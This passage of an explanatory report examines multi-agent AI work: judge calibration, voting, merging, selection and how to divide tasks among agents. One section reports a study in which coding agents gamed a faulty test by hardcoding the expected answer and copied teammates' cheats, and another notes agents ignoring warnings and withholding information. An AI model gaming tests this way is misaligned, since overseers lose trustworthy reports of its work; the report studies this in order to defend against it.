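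Human grades can also improve the judge itself. Zhao and colleagues gave their judge examples of experts' decisions on similar topics, which raised its correlation with the experts' ranking from 0.47 to 0.79. The statistical correction, by contrast, does not make the judge better at spotting a bad output. The purchasing department can learn from it that 200 of 1,000 profiles are bad, but not which ones.

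### Cheating that spreads between agents

The arithmetic above treats each output separately, but when agents can see one another's work, the verdict on one output can change how the agents produce the next one.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected the wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code to get around the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Some cheated anyway, for example by returning the expected answer for that one input.

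When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling the teams that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents who later saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

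Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a better catch rate than almost any other in this section. Of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record, 34% cheated too, though nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%.

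Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably apply. One is that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission, which they often cited in their written reasoning. The other is that agents learn a method that works from the record, which would explain why many of them copied rejected cheats.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 30% were cheating after three more rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings. Handing the next problem to a new agent also helped. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation. New agents that received only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, close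 to the 32% rate among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.

The experiments cover only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Most also used a single OpenAI model. The one Anthropic model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting.

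The results show that when agents check other agents, one falsely accepted output in a shared record can lead to many more bad ones. Even a nearly perfect reviewer may fail to contain the problem if the other agents can read what it rejected. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but these experiments did not test this. As a simple precaution, the analyst could keep each agent's profile in a separate folder, so that if one agent guesses a price and isn't caught, the other thirty-nine don't see the guess and do the same.

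### Who can stop reading?

Some developers already leave reading code to machines. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, writes "I don't read code anymore" and advises most other people to stop too. In Bronsdon's process, the agent that wrote a change first runs automated checks. Models from a different family then review the change, and a lead model verifies their findings and repeats the checks on the final version. Bronsdon handles exceptions and questions of judgement. Bronsdon excludes critical code from this advice where a failure could endanger lives, and accepts that models from different families can make the same mistake.

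Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence. In their economic model, people can safely automate a task only if checking the result costs less than they are willing to pay for the check. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of AI checks, so more work appears to be verified. But if the checker and the agent fail in the same ways, the work can drift away from what people wanted while the recorded share of verified work looks stable. The paper assumes these failures are correlated and does not measure the correlation. The experiments on similar models suggest the assumption is reasonable, though they don't show how large the effect is in everyday use.

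Bronsdon is right about work where the main check does not depend on a model's opinion, and where mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. For example, if a script converts supplier prices into euros, the analyst can compare its results with a few known conversions and gains little from reading the code. Mathematical proofs fit this description even better, as long as somebody reads what the theorem states.

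The warning from Catalini and colleagues applies where an AI's opinion is the only check and the real result arrives much later. Their examples include corporate strategy, where an agent can produce good quarterly figures and persuasive arguments years before anyone learns whether the strategy was sound. The same problem arises in assessing whether a supplier will be in business in three years. Three AI reviewers may agree that the risk is low because they all rely on the same optimistic annual report.

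Much ordinary software falls between these cases. Unlike a script that someone will run once, a program that people will have to change for ten years has to meet the standards of METR's maintainers, and passing the tests is poor evidence that it will. Bronsdon's rule of deciding what counts as passing before another model reviews the work is sensible. But at least some of the tests that decide acceptance should stay hidden from the agents, because in Vaid's experiments, telling agents that passing the visible tests meant acceptance was enough to start the cheating.

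The analyst can leave the mechanical checks on sources and prices to machines, and then spot-check a few. The analyst should personally check the risk ratings of the two or three firms most likely to win the order against the original documents, because the company may not discover a wrong rating until after it has placed the order.

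## When is a combined answer better than the best single agent's?

In the supplier report, three agents rated the same firm's risk, and two chose "low" while one chose "high". The analyst could accept the majority rating, choose the rating with the best evidence, or have another agent merge all three into a new assessment. These are all forms of aggregation, and they take more computing power than asking one agent once. Whether they give a better answer depends on what we compare them with.

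### Four baselines

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models' majority vote was right 84.3% of the time.

| Compared with | Accuracy | The vote is |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the 15 models | about 75% | nearly 10 points better |
| The best single model | 90.5% | 6 points worse |
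| The best single model with the same computing budget | not measured | unknown |
| An oracle that picks a right answer whenever any model gives one | 98.4% | 14 points worse |

Voting scores almost ten points higher on average than picking a model at random, but six points lower than using the best model. Finding the best model usually takes a set of graded answers to similar questions, so the average model is a fair baseline for someone without those answers.

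Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, simulated a person who can use graded answers to choose a model. They formed groups of five models, used half of the questions in each of ten benchmarks to find each group's best member, and scored that member on the other half. The best member got 84.7% right, compared with 78.1% for the group's most common answer and 65.5% for the average member.

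Nobody could use the oracle in practice, because using it requires knowing the right answers. Multiple-choice questions also inflate its score. If fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The oracle's 98.4% is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' claim that the models collectively "know" the answer.

The baseline that studies most often omit is the best single agent with the same computing budget as the group. A group of five agents makes at least five attempts, and the best agent could also make five attempts and return its most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies of agent groups. It found 123 comparisons in which the group beat a single attempt by one model and the study also reported a result for repeated attempts. In 53 of these, the group did not beat the repeated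 attempts.

In one of the nine studies, five agents debated by reading one another's answers and revising their own. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5%, and a simple vote over the five first answers 74.7%. Debate therefore looks useful compared with a single attempt but harmful compared with a vote. The nine studies are not a random sample, since six of them were designed to scrutinise claims about groups, and most of the 53 lost wins were so small that they could have been due to chance.

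Some results favour groups over a single agent even when both use similar computing power. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) tested methods using up to about twenty times the computing power of one attempt. Repeated attempts by one model scored at most 68.7%, compared with 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for a "mixture of agents", in which models read and merge other models' answers over several layers. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that debating groups of small models beat one long chain of reasoning by between 0.2 and 9.9 points, but that independent attempts followed by a vote had the same advantage.

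For the risk rating, then, the analyst should compare three different agents with three attempts by the best one.

### Voting

Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right (0.8³, or 51.2% of the time) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, almost ten percentage points more than any single agent.

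Now suppose that all three fail together on 10% of tasks. To be right on 80% of all tasks, each agent has to be right on 88.9% of the others (0.8 ÷ 0.9). If errors on those other tasks are independent, the majority is right on 96.6% of them, which is 86.9% of all tasks. The shared failures matter more as the group grows. A majority vote of nine agents would be right on 98.0% of tasks if all errors were independent, but on only 89.9% with the shared failures, and adding more agents could not raise that above 90%.

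Voting can also do worse than the best agent when errors are independent, if the other agents are much weaker. If one agent is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right only 86.8% of the time. If the two weaker agents are equally accurate, each must be right more than 75% of the time for the vote to beat the best agent.

The vote on Colombian law had both problems. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues blame these correlated errors for the vote's poor result, but the weakest models were right only 58% of the time, which would also have lowered the vote's accuracy.

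Results from other subjects are similar. Chen formed all 455 trios from 15 models and found that a trio's vote was on average 10 points less accurate than its best member on hard questions, and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of 12 models answered 88.0% of medical questions correctly and cost 10.2 times as much as the best model, which answered 88.3% correctly. The best possible committee of four reached 89.4%, but choosing its members required knowing the answers.

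Voting works better when the agents are about equally good. When Chen matched models for accuracy, three different models scored an average of 2.7 points higher on one test than three attempts by the best one. On a maths test, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports larger gains for small models. On knowledge questions, mixed teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by at least 10 points in 19 combinations of team and task.

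Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, explain when it makes sense to include a weaker model. If errors are independent, a group of a given size should consist of the most accurate models. If errors are correlated, a less accurate model may add more because it makes different mistakes. Correlation also leaves an error rate that no number of models can remove. In their model of yes-or-no questions, where every model has accuracy *α* and each pair has an underlying correlation *ρ*, this minimum is

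Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*) ÷ √*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models would be wrong 11.7% of the time.

### Tasks on which every agent fails

The co-failure rate is the share of tasks on which every agent in the group is wrong. Chen points out that if this rate is *β*, no method that returns one of the agents' own answers can be right more than 1 − *β* of the time. This limit applies to votes and to routers, programs that send each task to the agent they expect to do best. A vote or a router can therefore improve on the best agent's accuracy by at most that agent's error rate minus the co-failure rate.

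Researchers more often report the average correlation between pairs of agents' errors, but this average doesn't determine the co-failure rate. The table below shows which agents are wrong on each of four tasks, in two imaginary groups of three agents (A, B and C).

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Ceiling | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A, B and C | A | B | C | 75% | 75% |
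| Group 2 | nobody | A and B | A and C | B and C | 100% | 25% |

In both groups, every agent is wrong on two tasks and every pair is wrong together on one, so the correlation between any two agents is zero. But the co-failure rate is 25% in the first group and zero in the second. The second group has the higher ceiling, but its vote is far less accurate because the wrong agents outvote the right one on three of the tasks. A high ceiling therefore helps only someone who can tell which agent is right.

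Chen measured the ceiling for groups of up to 67 models:

| Test | Models | Questions | Best model | Ceiling | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |

A standard calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of the maths questions, less than half the actual rate. All the models failed together on only 17 questions, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. The science result depended heavily on the format. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions, there were 10 that no model got right. The analyst's agents have no list of options to choose from, so they probably fail together more often than multiple-choice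 tests suggest.

On the maths questions, a perfect router would have beaten the best model by 11 points. Chen tested real routers on a smaller group of 15 models and a mixture of easier questions, where the best model was right 92.3% of the time and a perfect router would have been right 96.7% of the time. One trained router achieved 9% of that possible gain, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Two others did worse than always using the best model. A language model that chose using descriptions of each model's strengths sent every question to the best one. The wording of a question seems to be little help in predicting which model will be right when they disagree. Routers might do better where the models' strengths differ more, but Chen did not train any on the larger group.

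### Averaging estimates

An average can be more accurate than the best single answer because it need not equal any of the original answers. If one agent estimates a supplier's annual output at 80,000 units and another estimates it at 120,000, the average may be exactly right even though both agents are wrong. This can happen only if some estimates are too high and others too low.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how often that happens by splitting each error into a part that a model repeats every time it answers the question and a part that varies between attempts. For the typical model, the repeated part made up 90.6% of the variance. Averaging thirty answers divides only the other 9.4% by thirty, which leaves 90.9% of the variance of a single answer, so thirty copies of a model did little better than one.

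Mixing different models helped somewhat more. A team of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each model had on average. But it was no better than a team of copies of the best of the five, and none of 4,928 mixtures clearly beat the most accurate model in the study. A mixture's error depended almost entirely on its members' average accuracy, and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were. For these small models, which answered without extended reasoning, replacing a weak member with a more accurate one would have helped more than adding variety.

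### Letting the agents discuss

The same agents also debated for three rounds. The spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the error they shared hardly changed. The improvement was at least as large for agents that revised their answers without seeing other agents' answers.

Discussion can correct wrong agents but also mislead right ones. Suppose each round corrects 20% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones. If half the agents are right at the start, accuracy rises to 55% after one round. If 80% are right, it falls to 76%. Over more rounds, accuracy in both cases moves towards 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives a general formula for this threshold, which helps to explain why debate can improve weak groups and harm strong ones.

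If every agent starts with the same information, discussion cannot add any. It can help more when agents hold different evidence, can use an outside check such as a test, or make different mistakes. Even then, they have to share what they know. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five copies of a small model each saw part of the evidence for a choice between four candidates. After debating, they were right 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single copy that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. Stronger models would probably share evidence better.

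Debate also makes agreement less informative. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, debating agents all settled on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. The analyst should therefore collect the three risk ratings before letting any agent see another's.

### Selecting from many attempts

For some tasks it is easier to recognise a right answer than to produce one. Suppose an agent is right 30% of the time and makes ten independent attempts. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A selector, which could be a person or a machine, then has to find a right answer among the ten. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and returns one of the accepted answers at random.

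Each attempt has a 27% chance of being right and accepted, and a 14% chance of being wrong and accepted. The selector therefore accepts 41% of attempts, and 27 ÷ 41, or 66%, of those are right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula for the chance of returning a right answer after *N* attempts:

(0.27 ÷ 0.41) × (1 − (1 − 0.41)ᴺ).

With ten attempts, this comes to about 66%. The next table also shows a stricter selector, which accepts 90% of right answers but only 5% of wrong ones.

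| Attempts | At least one is right | Selector accepts 20% of wrong answers | Selector accepts 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% | 74% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% | 86% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 66% | 89% |

After ten attempts, further attempts barely improve the weaker selector's result. Accepting every right answer instead of 90% would raise that result only to 68%, so rejecting more wrong answers would help much more. A single attempt by a better agent that is right 70% of the time would beat this arrangement.

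Real attempts are less independent than this. Iyengar examined a small model that solved maths problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With many more attempts, a right answer appeared for 98% of problems, but the most common answer, which a vote would select, was right for only about 43%.

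Choosing better among attempts can improve results more than making extra attempts. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) compares ways of choosing among programs that a model wrote. A random choice was right 66.2% of the time. Increasing the number of programs from 8 to 64 raised an earlier AI selector's accuracy from 73.6% to 73.7%, while a perfect selector's accuracy would have risen from 81.1% to 86.3%.

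Measuring where correct answers are lost helps show what to improve. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) did this for a small coding model that wrote up to 500 programs per task. On one benchmark, the model wrote at least one correct program for 80.3% of tasks, and the selection method chose a correct one for 54.7%. The best possible use of the same test results would have raised that to 61.7%. The selection rule therefore accounted for 7 percentage points of the loss, and weak tests for almost 19. On the other 20% of tasks, the model wrote no correct program.

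Sometimes the main problem is producing a correct answer rather than selecting it. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that selection already reached about 95% of the score that perfect selection would give. Most puzzles had been solved either by most of the attempts or by none, so the researchers needed new kinds of attempt.

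### Merging answers

When every agent is wrong, votes and selectors fail, but merging can still succeed because it can produce an answer that no agent gave. If one profile of a supplier has its debts right and its turnover wrong, and another has the reverse, a merging agent can take the right figure from each. *ReSolve* (2026) notes that a merged answer can therefore be better than the one an oracle would pick from the existing answers.

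A right answer after merging doesn't prove that merging helped, because the model may have solved the problem from scratch. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, tested this by giving a small model 60 competition maths problems. In one condition the model read four earlier attempts before answering, and in another it saw only the problem.

| Right answers among the four attempts | Merging | Solving afresh | Voting |
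|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When every attempt was wrong, reading them made the model less accurate. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered its accuracy, so the extra text may have been part of the cause. When only one attempt was right, merging did much better than voting, which rarely picks an answer that only one agent gave. When two or more were right, voting did at least as well and needed no extra computing. But nobody knows in advance how many attempts are right.

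The model could combine partial answers when the task clearly required it. Farmanfarmaian also set problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each found in a different wrong attempt. Merging gave the right answer 76.7% of the time, and solving the problem from scratch never did. Such cases may be rare in ordinary work. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), every attempt was wrong but the merged answer was right on only about 1% of all questions. Merging helped more often by overruling the majority vote. It did so on 5% to 7% of questions and was right in more than four fifths of those cases.

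Merging answers in pairs may help. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes an agent that merged four solutions to one International Physics Olympiad problem into two, and then into one. The reasoning is that finding the wrong one of two conflicting solutions is easier than judging a solution on its own. The analyst can likewise put the "low" and "high" assessments side by side and ask which facts they disagree on.

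A merged answer needs its own check, because checks on the original answers don't cover it. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a judge could combine correct parts of several failed solutions to a visual puzzle. The judge drew the merged solution directly instead of writing a program for it, so the system could not test it in the usual way. An agent that merges two checked supplier profiles could still attach a correct figure to the wrong source.

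### When the best idea is the only one that matters

Some of the analyst's tasks have no single right answer. Suppose the head of purchasing wants a plan in case the chosen supplier fails, and ten agents each propose one. The company needs only one good plan, so it doesn't matter if the other nine are bad. Voting would be a strange way to choose, because the most common plan is probably the most obvious one.

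If the quality of plans follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the average plan, and the best of forty is 2.16 better. Choosing the plan with the highest score achieves only *r* times this gain on average, where *r* is the correlation between the scores and the plans' true quality.

With a correlation of 0.5, choosing from ten plans gains 0.77 standard deviations, which is less than a perfect selector would gain from three. Adding thirty more plans raises the gain to 1.08, while keeping the original ten and raising the correlation to 0.8 gives 1.23. So when plans take little effort to produce, better judgement can easily help more than another batch of plans. In this case, good judgement depends on knowing what the company can afford and how its factory works, which the analyst may know much better than any agent.

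These gains also assume that the plans differ. If half of the variation in quality is common to all ten plans because they rest on the same assumptions, a perfect selector gains only 1.09 standard deviations instead of 1.54. Such overlap is a concern because Tieman and Markou found that 38 models from 20 providers answered open-ended prompts with fairly similar meanings.

There is less evidence on open-ended work than on maths and multiple choice. *Compute as Teacher* found that merging beat the selection methods it tried on HealthBench, a test of health advice. That makes sense for advice, because a merged answer can include a warning that one of the originals missed. But a merged contingency plan could be worse than either original if the two depend on different suppliers or different amounts of stock.

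### What the analyst can add

The analyst can improve the group by choosing agents that are accurate and make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou tried to find such agents without graded answers. They measured how well two models' replies to unrelated prompts compressed together as computer files, on the theory that models that write alike also make similar mistakes. Groups chosen to differ on this measure gave wrong majority answers to 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for other groups of similar ability. The improvement is small, partly because today's models are so alike.

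Giving the agents different evidence may help more. One agent could assess the supplier from its accounts, another from court records and a third from the company's own delivery data. All three could still misread their evidence, but they would no longer all depend on the same optimistic annual report.

The analyst could then test the group on past suppliers whose outcomes are known. Thirty cases would be enough to show whether one agent is much better than the others, but too few to measure a low co-failure rate. Even if the agents never all failed on the same case, the true rate could still be almost 10%.

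Disagreement between agents also helps the analyst decide what to read. In Tieman and Markou's groups of five models, at least three agreed on a right answer for 72.4% of questions and on a wrong one for 11.4%. A person who checked only the remaining 16% would miss the wrong answers that most of the models agreed on. All five agreed on a right answer for 28.0% of questions and on a wrong one for 1.4%. Checking every answer that wasn't unanimous would leave very few errors but would mean reading 71% of the answers. For the supplier report, the analyst could require unanimity for the few firms that might win the order and accept a majority for the others. The firm with two low ratings and one high one would then need a closer look only if it might win the order.

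## How should a task be divided among agents and the parts put back together?

The three agents that rated one firm's risk all attempted the same task, but in most of the supplier report each agent does one part and somebody has to join the parts. Errors can arise in the joining, as when the price column mixed figures before and after tax. A more precise specification does not always prevent such errors.

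Suppose suppliers 12 and 30 are both outside the EU, and the company would pay 6% import duty on goods from either. Including shipping, supplier 12 charges €10.00 per unit and supplier 30 charges €9.70. The analyst's specification asks for prices before tax. The agent working on supplier 12 treats duty as a tax and records €10.00. The agent working on supplier 30 treats duty as part of the cost of getting the goods to the plant and records €10.28. Supplier 12 looks cheaper, although supplier 30 is cheaper under either definition. If the company therefore orders 20,000 units from supplier 12, it overpays by at least €6,000.

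Both figures have good sources and a reasonable reading of the specification behind them, so the mistake appears only when someone compares the two.

### What the parts have to share

Two parts of a task depend on each other if one needs the other's result, or if both change the same thing. The forty profiles hardly depend on one another, but the ranking depends on all of them. Shared context is what every agent knows, such as the specification and the decisions made so far. An interface is the agreed format for passing a result from one part to the next, including definitions and units. The two agents in the example had the same context, but the interface didn't specify what "price" meant.

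Small ambiguities matter more as the number of parts grows. If each of forty agents independently has a 95% chance of reading "before tax" in the usual way, the chance that all forty do is only 13%. Copies of one model would agree more often, but they could all share the wrong reading. A better interface would have every agent report the unit price, shipping and duty in separate columns, and have a script add them up. Cost is then defined only in the script, so the analyst can change the definition later without anyone redoing the research.

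Letting agents talk to each other may do little to solve such problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 650 programming tasks, each shared between two agents who could send messages as they worked. The researchers then merged the two agents' code and tested it. Pairs lost nearly half the capability that the same models showed alone, and the messages made almost no difference. In one case, an agent warned its partner that adding a certain section would make their versions conflict. The partner acknowledged the warning and added the section anyway. Other agents left direct questions unanswered or never did what they had promised. The researchers chose tasks in which the two halves were likely to collide, so pairs would lose less on tasks that divide more cleanly.

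Agents may also withhold useful information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models, now old, in a setting where helping had no downside and they were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of models that had struggled to coordinate. This is another reason to specify the interface between agents rather than rely on conversation.

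### Four arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step combines their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the parts, checks the results and may assign another round of work. In a decentralised team, the agents have no leader and discuss the work until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets some agents talk directly to each other.

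These arrangements need very different amounts of communication. Forty agents have 40 lines of communication if they all report to one orchestrator, but 780 (40 × 39 ÷ 2) if they all talk to one another.

The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Instructions, tools and computing budgets stayed the same, so the members of a team shared the budget that a single agent had to itself. The table gives average success rates for the single agent and two of the four teams.

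| Kind of task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

In relative terms, results ranged from an 80.8% gain for centralised teams in financial analysis to a 70% loss for independent teams in planning. Decentralised teams did best at web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, so adopting a team without considering the task would have brought no gain on average.

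The records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. A single agent doing financial analysis made its searches one after another and covered too little ground. A centralised team gave regulatory news to one agent, company filings to another and the effects on operations to a third, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In the Minecraft-based planning game, a single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting it. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked materials that every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting. Centralised teams took an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and their messages used up tokens that the agents needed for planning.

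Computer scientists have long studied how much faster a job gets when many machines share it. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, report that teams of language models follow the same classical laws. The best known is Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work can be split among *n* agents and the rest has to be done in sequence, the job gets faster by a factor of

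1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *n*).

If 80% of the work on the supplier report can be split among agents, ten agents finish it 3.6 times as fast as one, forty finish it 4.5 times as fast, and no number of agents can finish it more than 5 times as fast. These figures leave out coordination time. The sequential part includes settling the definitions before the agents start and ranking the suppliers after they finish, which are also the stages where the analyst is most likely to be needed.

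### How far to trust the 45% rule

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A team then has less room to improve on the single agent, but coordination takes as much effort as before. This rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

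The same data include exceptions. OpenAI's models succeeded on 46.5% of the financial tasks when working alone, just over the threshold, and on 79% when working as centralised teams. Xin Liu, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that businesses should invest in both single agents and teams, because teams still help on tasks that divide naturally. In the later journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

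The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than the 94% suggests. The threshold comes from a term in Kim and colleagues' model for how the effect of adding agents depends on a single agent's success rate. When they allowed for having only six benchmarks, that term was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. A related term stayed distinguishable, and they count it as confirmation, but on its own it shows mainly that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better.

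The full model explained 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it. A much simpler version, which used only the capability of the AI model, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little. The full model correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of new cases from the same benchmarks, but it was much less reliable at predicting success rates on a kind of task that was not in the data used to fit it.

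The study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates, based on records of the runs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Measured by wrong answers, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The estimates are also hard to interpret, because the study records no coordination failures in independent teams, which don't coordinate. The simpler error counts are more useful. Agents working alone forgot or left out something established earlier in 16% to 25% of cases, independent teams in 24%, and centralised teams in 8%. An orchestrator that reads every part seems to be good at noticing omissions.

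The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind today's. Better models push more tasks past 45%, which on its own would favour single agents, although people also give better models harder tasks. The token budgets matter at least as much. Each attempt used an average of 4,800 tokens, or roughly 3,600 words, and dividing these among several agents leaves each with almost no tokens for reasoning.

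Agents have done much better as a team when they could share findings as they worked. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents without fixed roles shared their findings in a common folder while working on unfamiliar puzzle games. A team solved as many games as four times that number of agents working independently. In another task, four communicating agents built a program for recognising handwritten digits in 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human entry and 3,160 for the best of four agents working separately. Park and colleagues add that independent agents may still do better when computing power is short or when nobody can measure progress clearly. A supplier report has no running score, so the agents working on it can't easily tell which shared findings are worth following.

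### Getting stuck on one idea

Sharing has a disadvantage on hard problems, because agents that read one another's work tend to pursue the same idea. Lattimer and colleagues call such a line of reasoning an "idea basin". Management researchers call a similar problem in human groups "groupthink", but agents may be more prone to it. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave agents the starting beliefs of people who had discussed a problem in groups. The agents reached full agreement far more often than the human groups, which did so 24% of the time. Almost every agent spoke, whereas about 20% of the people had stayed silent.

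A single agent can get stuck too. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that separate runs of the same agent on the same research task often levelled off at quite different scores, and that considerable extra computing did not close the gaps. The remedy was to start several copies of the agent from the same files but with an empty conversation, let them work for a fixed time, and continue from the best one. Over 13 long tasks, this beat a single uninterrupted run by 66% and the best of several separate runs by 44%, with equal computing power. Since the copies kept the files and lost only the conversation, the agent's earlier reasoning probably helped keep it stuck.

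Lattimer and colleagues designed their phased organisation to combine variety with teamwork. Agents that work apart keep their different ideas but can't correct or build on each other's, while agents that work together from the start can do both but converge too soon. In the phased organisation, agents first explore alternative approaches, and a team forms to check an answer only when it looks promising. Using GPT-6.1 Sol, independent agents solved 35% of the 23 research-level problems, an ordinary team of four solved 57%, and the phased organisation solved 78%.

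These percentages correspond to 8, 18 and 13 problems. The improvement from 8 to 18 is unlikely to be luck. If two equally good arrangements differed on only ten problems, all ten would favour the same one about once in 500 times. But only five problems separate the phased organisation from the ordinary team, and all five would favour the same one once in 16 times. The result is good evidence that organisation matters on very hard mathematics, but only suggestive evidence that the phases are better than an ordinary team of four. If the phased organisation also used more computing power, some of its advantage came from that.

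In a separate set of tests called ProgramLab, Lattimer and colleagues had the same ten agents work either as one group or as several teams. The better structure depended on the task and gained up to 13 percentage points. This agrees with contingency theory from management research, the view that no structure is best for every kind of work.

Agents can also learn how to organise themselves. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026), teams worked out their own roles and phases from 15 mathematics problems and 25 problems in other subjects. They scored 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks, while their strongest member scored 48.8% alone and 58.7% when given the team's computing power. Always picking the best of the members' separate answers would have scored 59.0%, so the teams must have solved problems that no member solved alone. Kim and colleagues'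 rule would have favoured a single agent here, because the strongest member already averaged above 45%. Teams gained most on benchmarks where members could recognise correct reasoning once one of them produced it.

### When the joins can be checked

Mathematics suits large teams because the interfaces between its parts can be exact. An agent writing a formal proof in Lean can divide a theorem into smaller statements, called lemmas, and give each to another agent. Once a lemma has a proof, any other agent can rely on it without knowing how the proof works. Lean also checks that the lemmas together imply the theorem, which catches the kind of mismatch that spoiled the price column.

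This helps explain how teams have become so large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that dozens of agents produced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. By November, a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem by other means, so the agents did not have to discover the overall plan.

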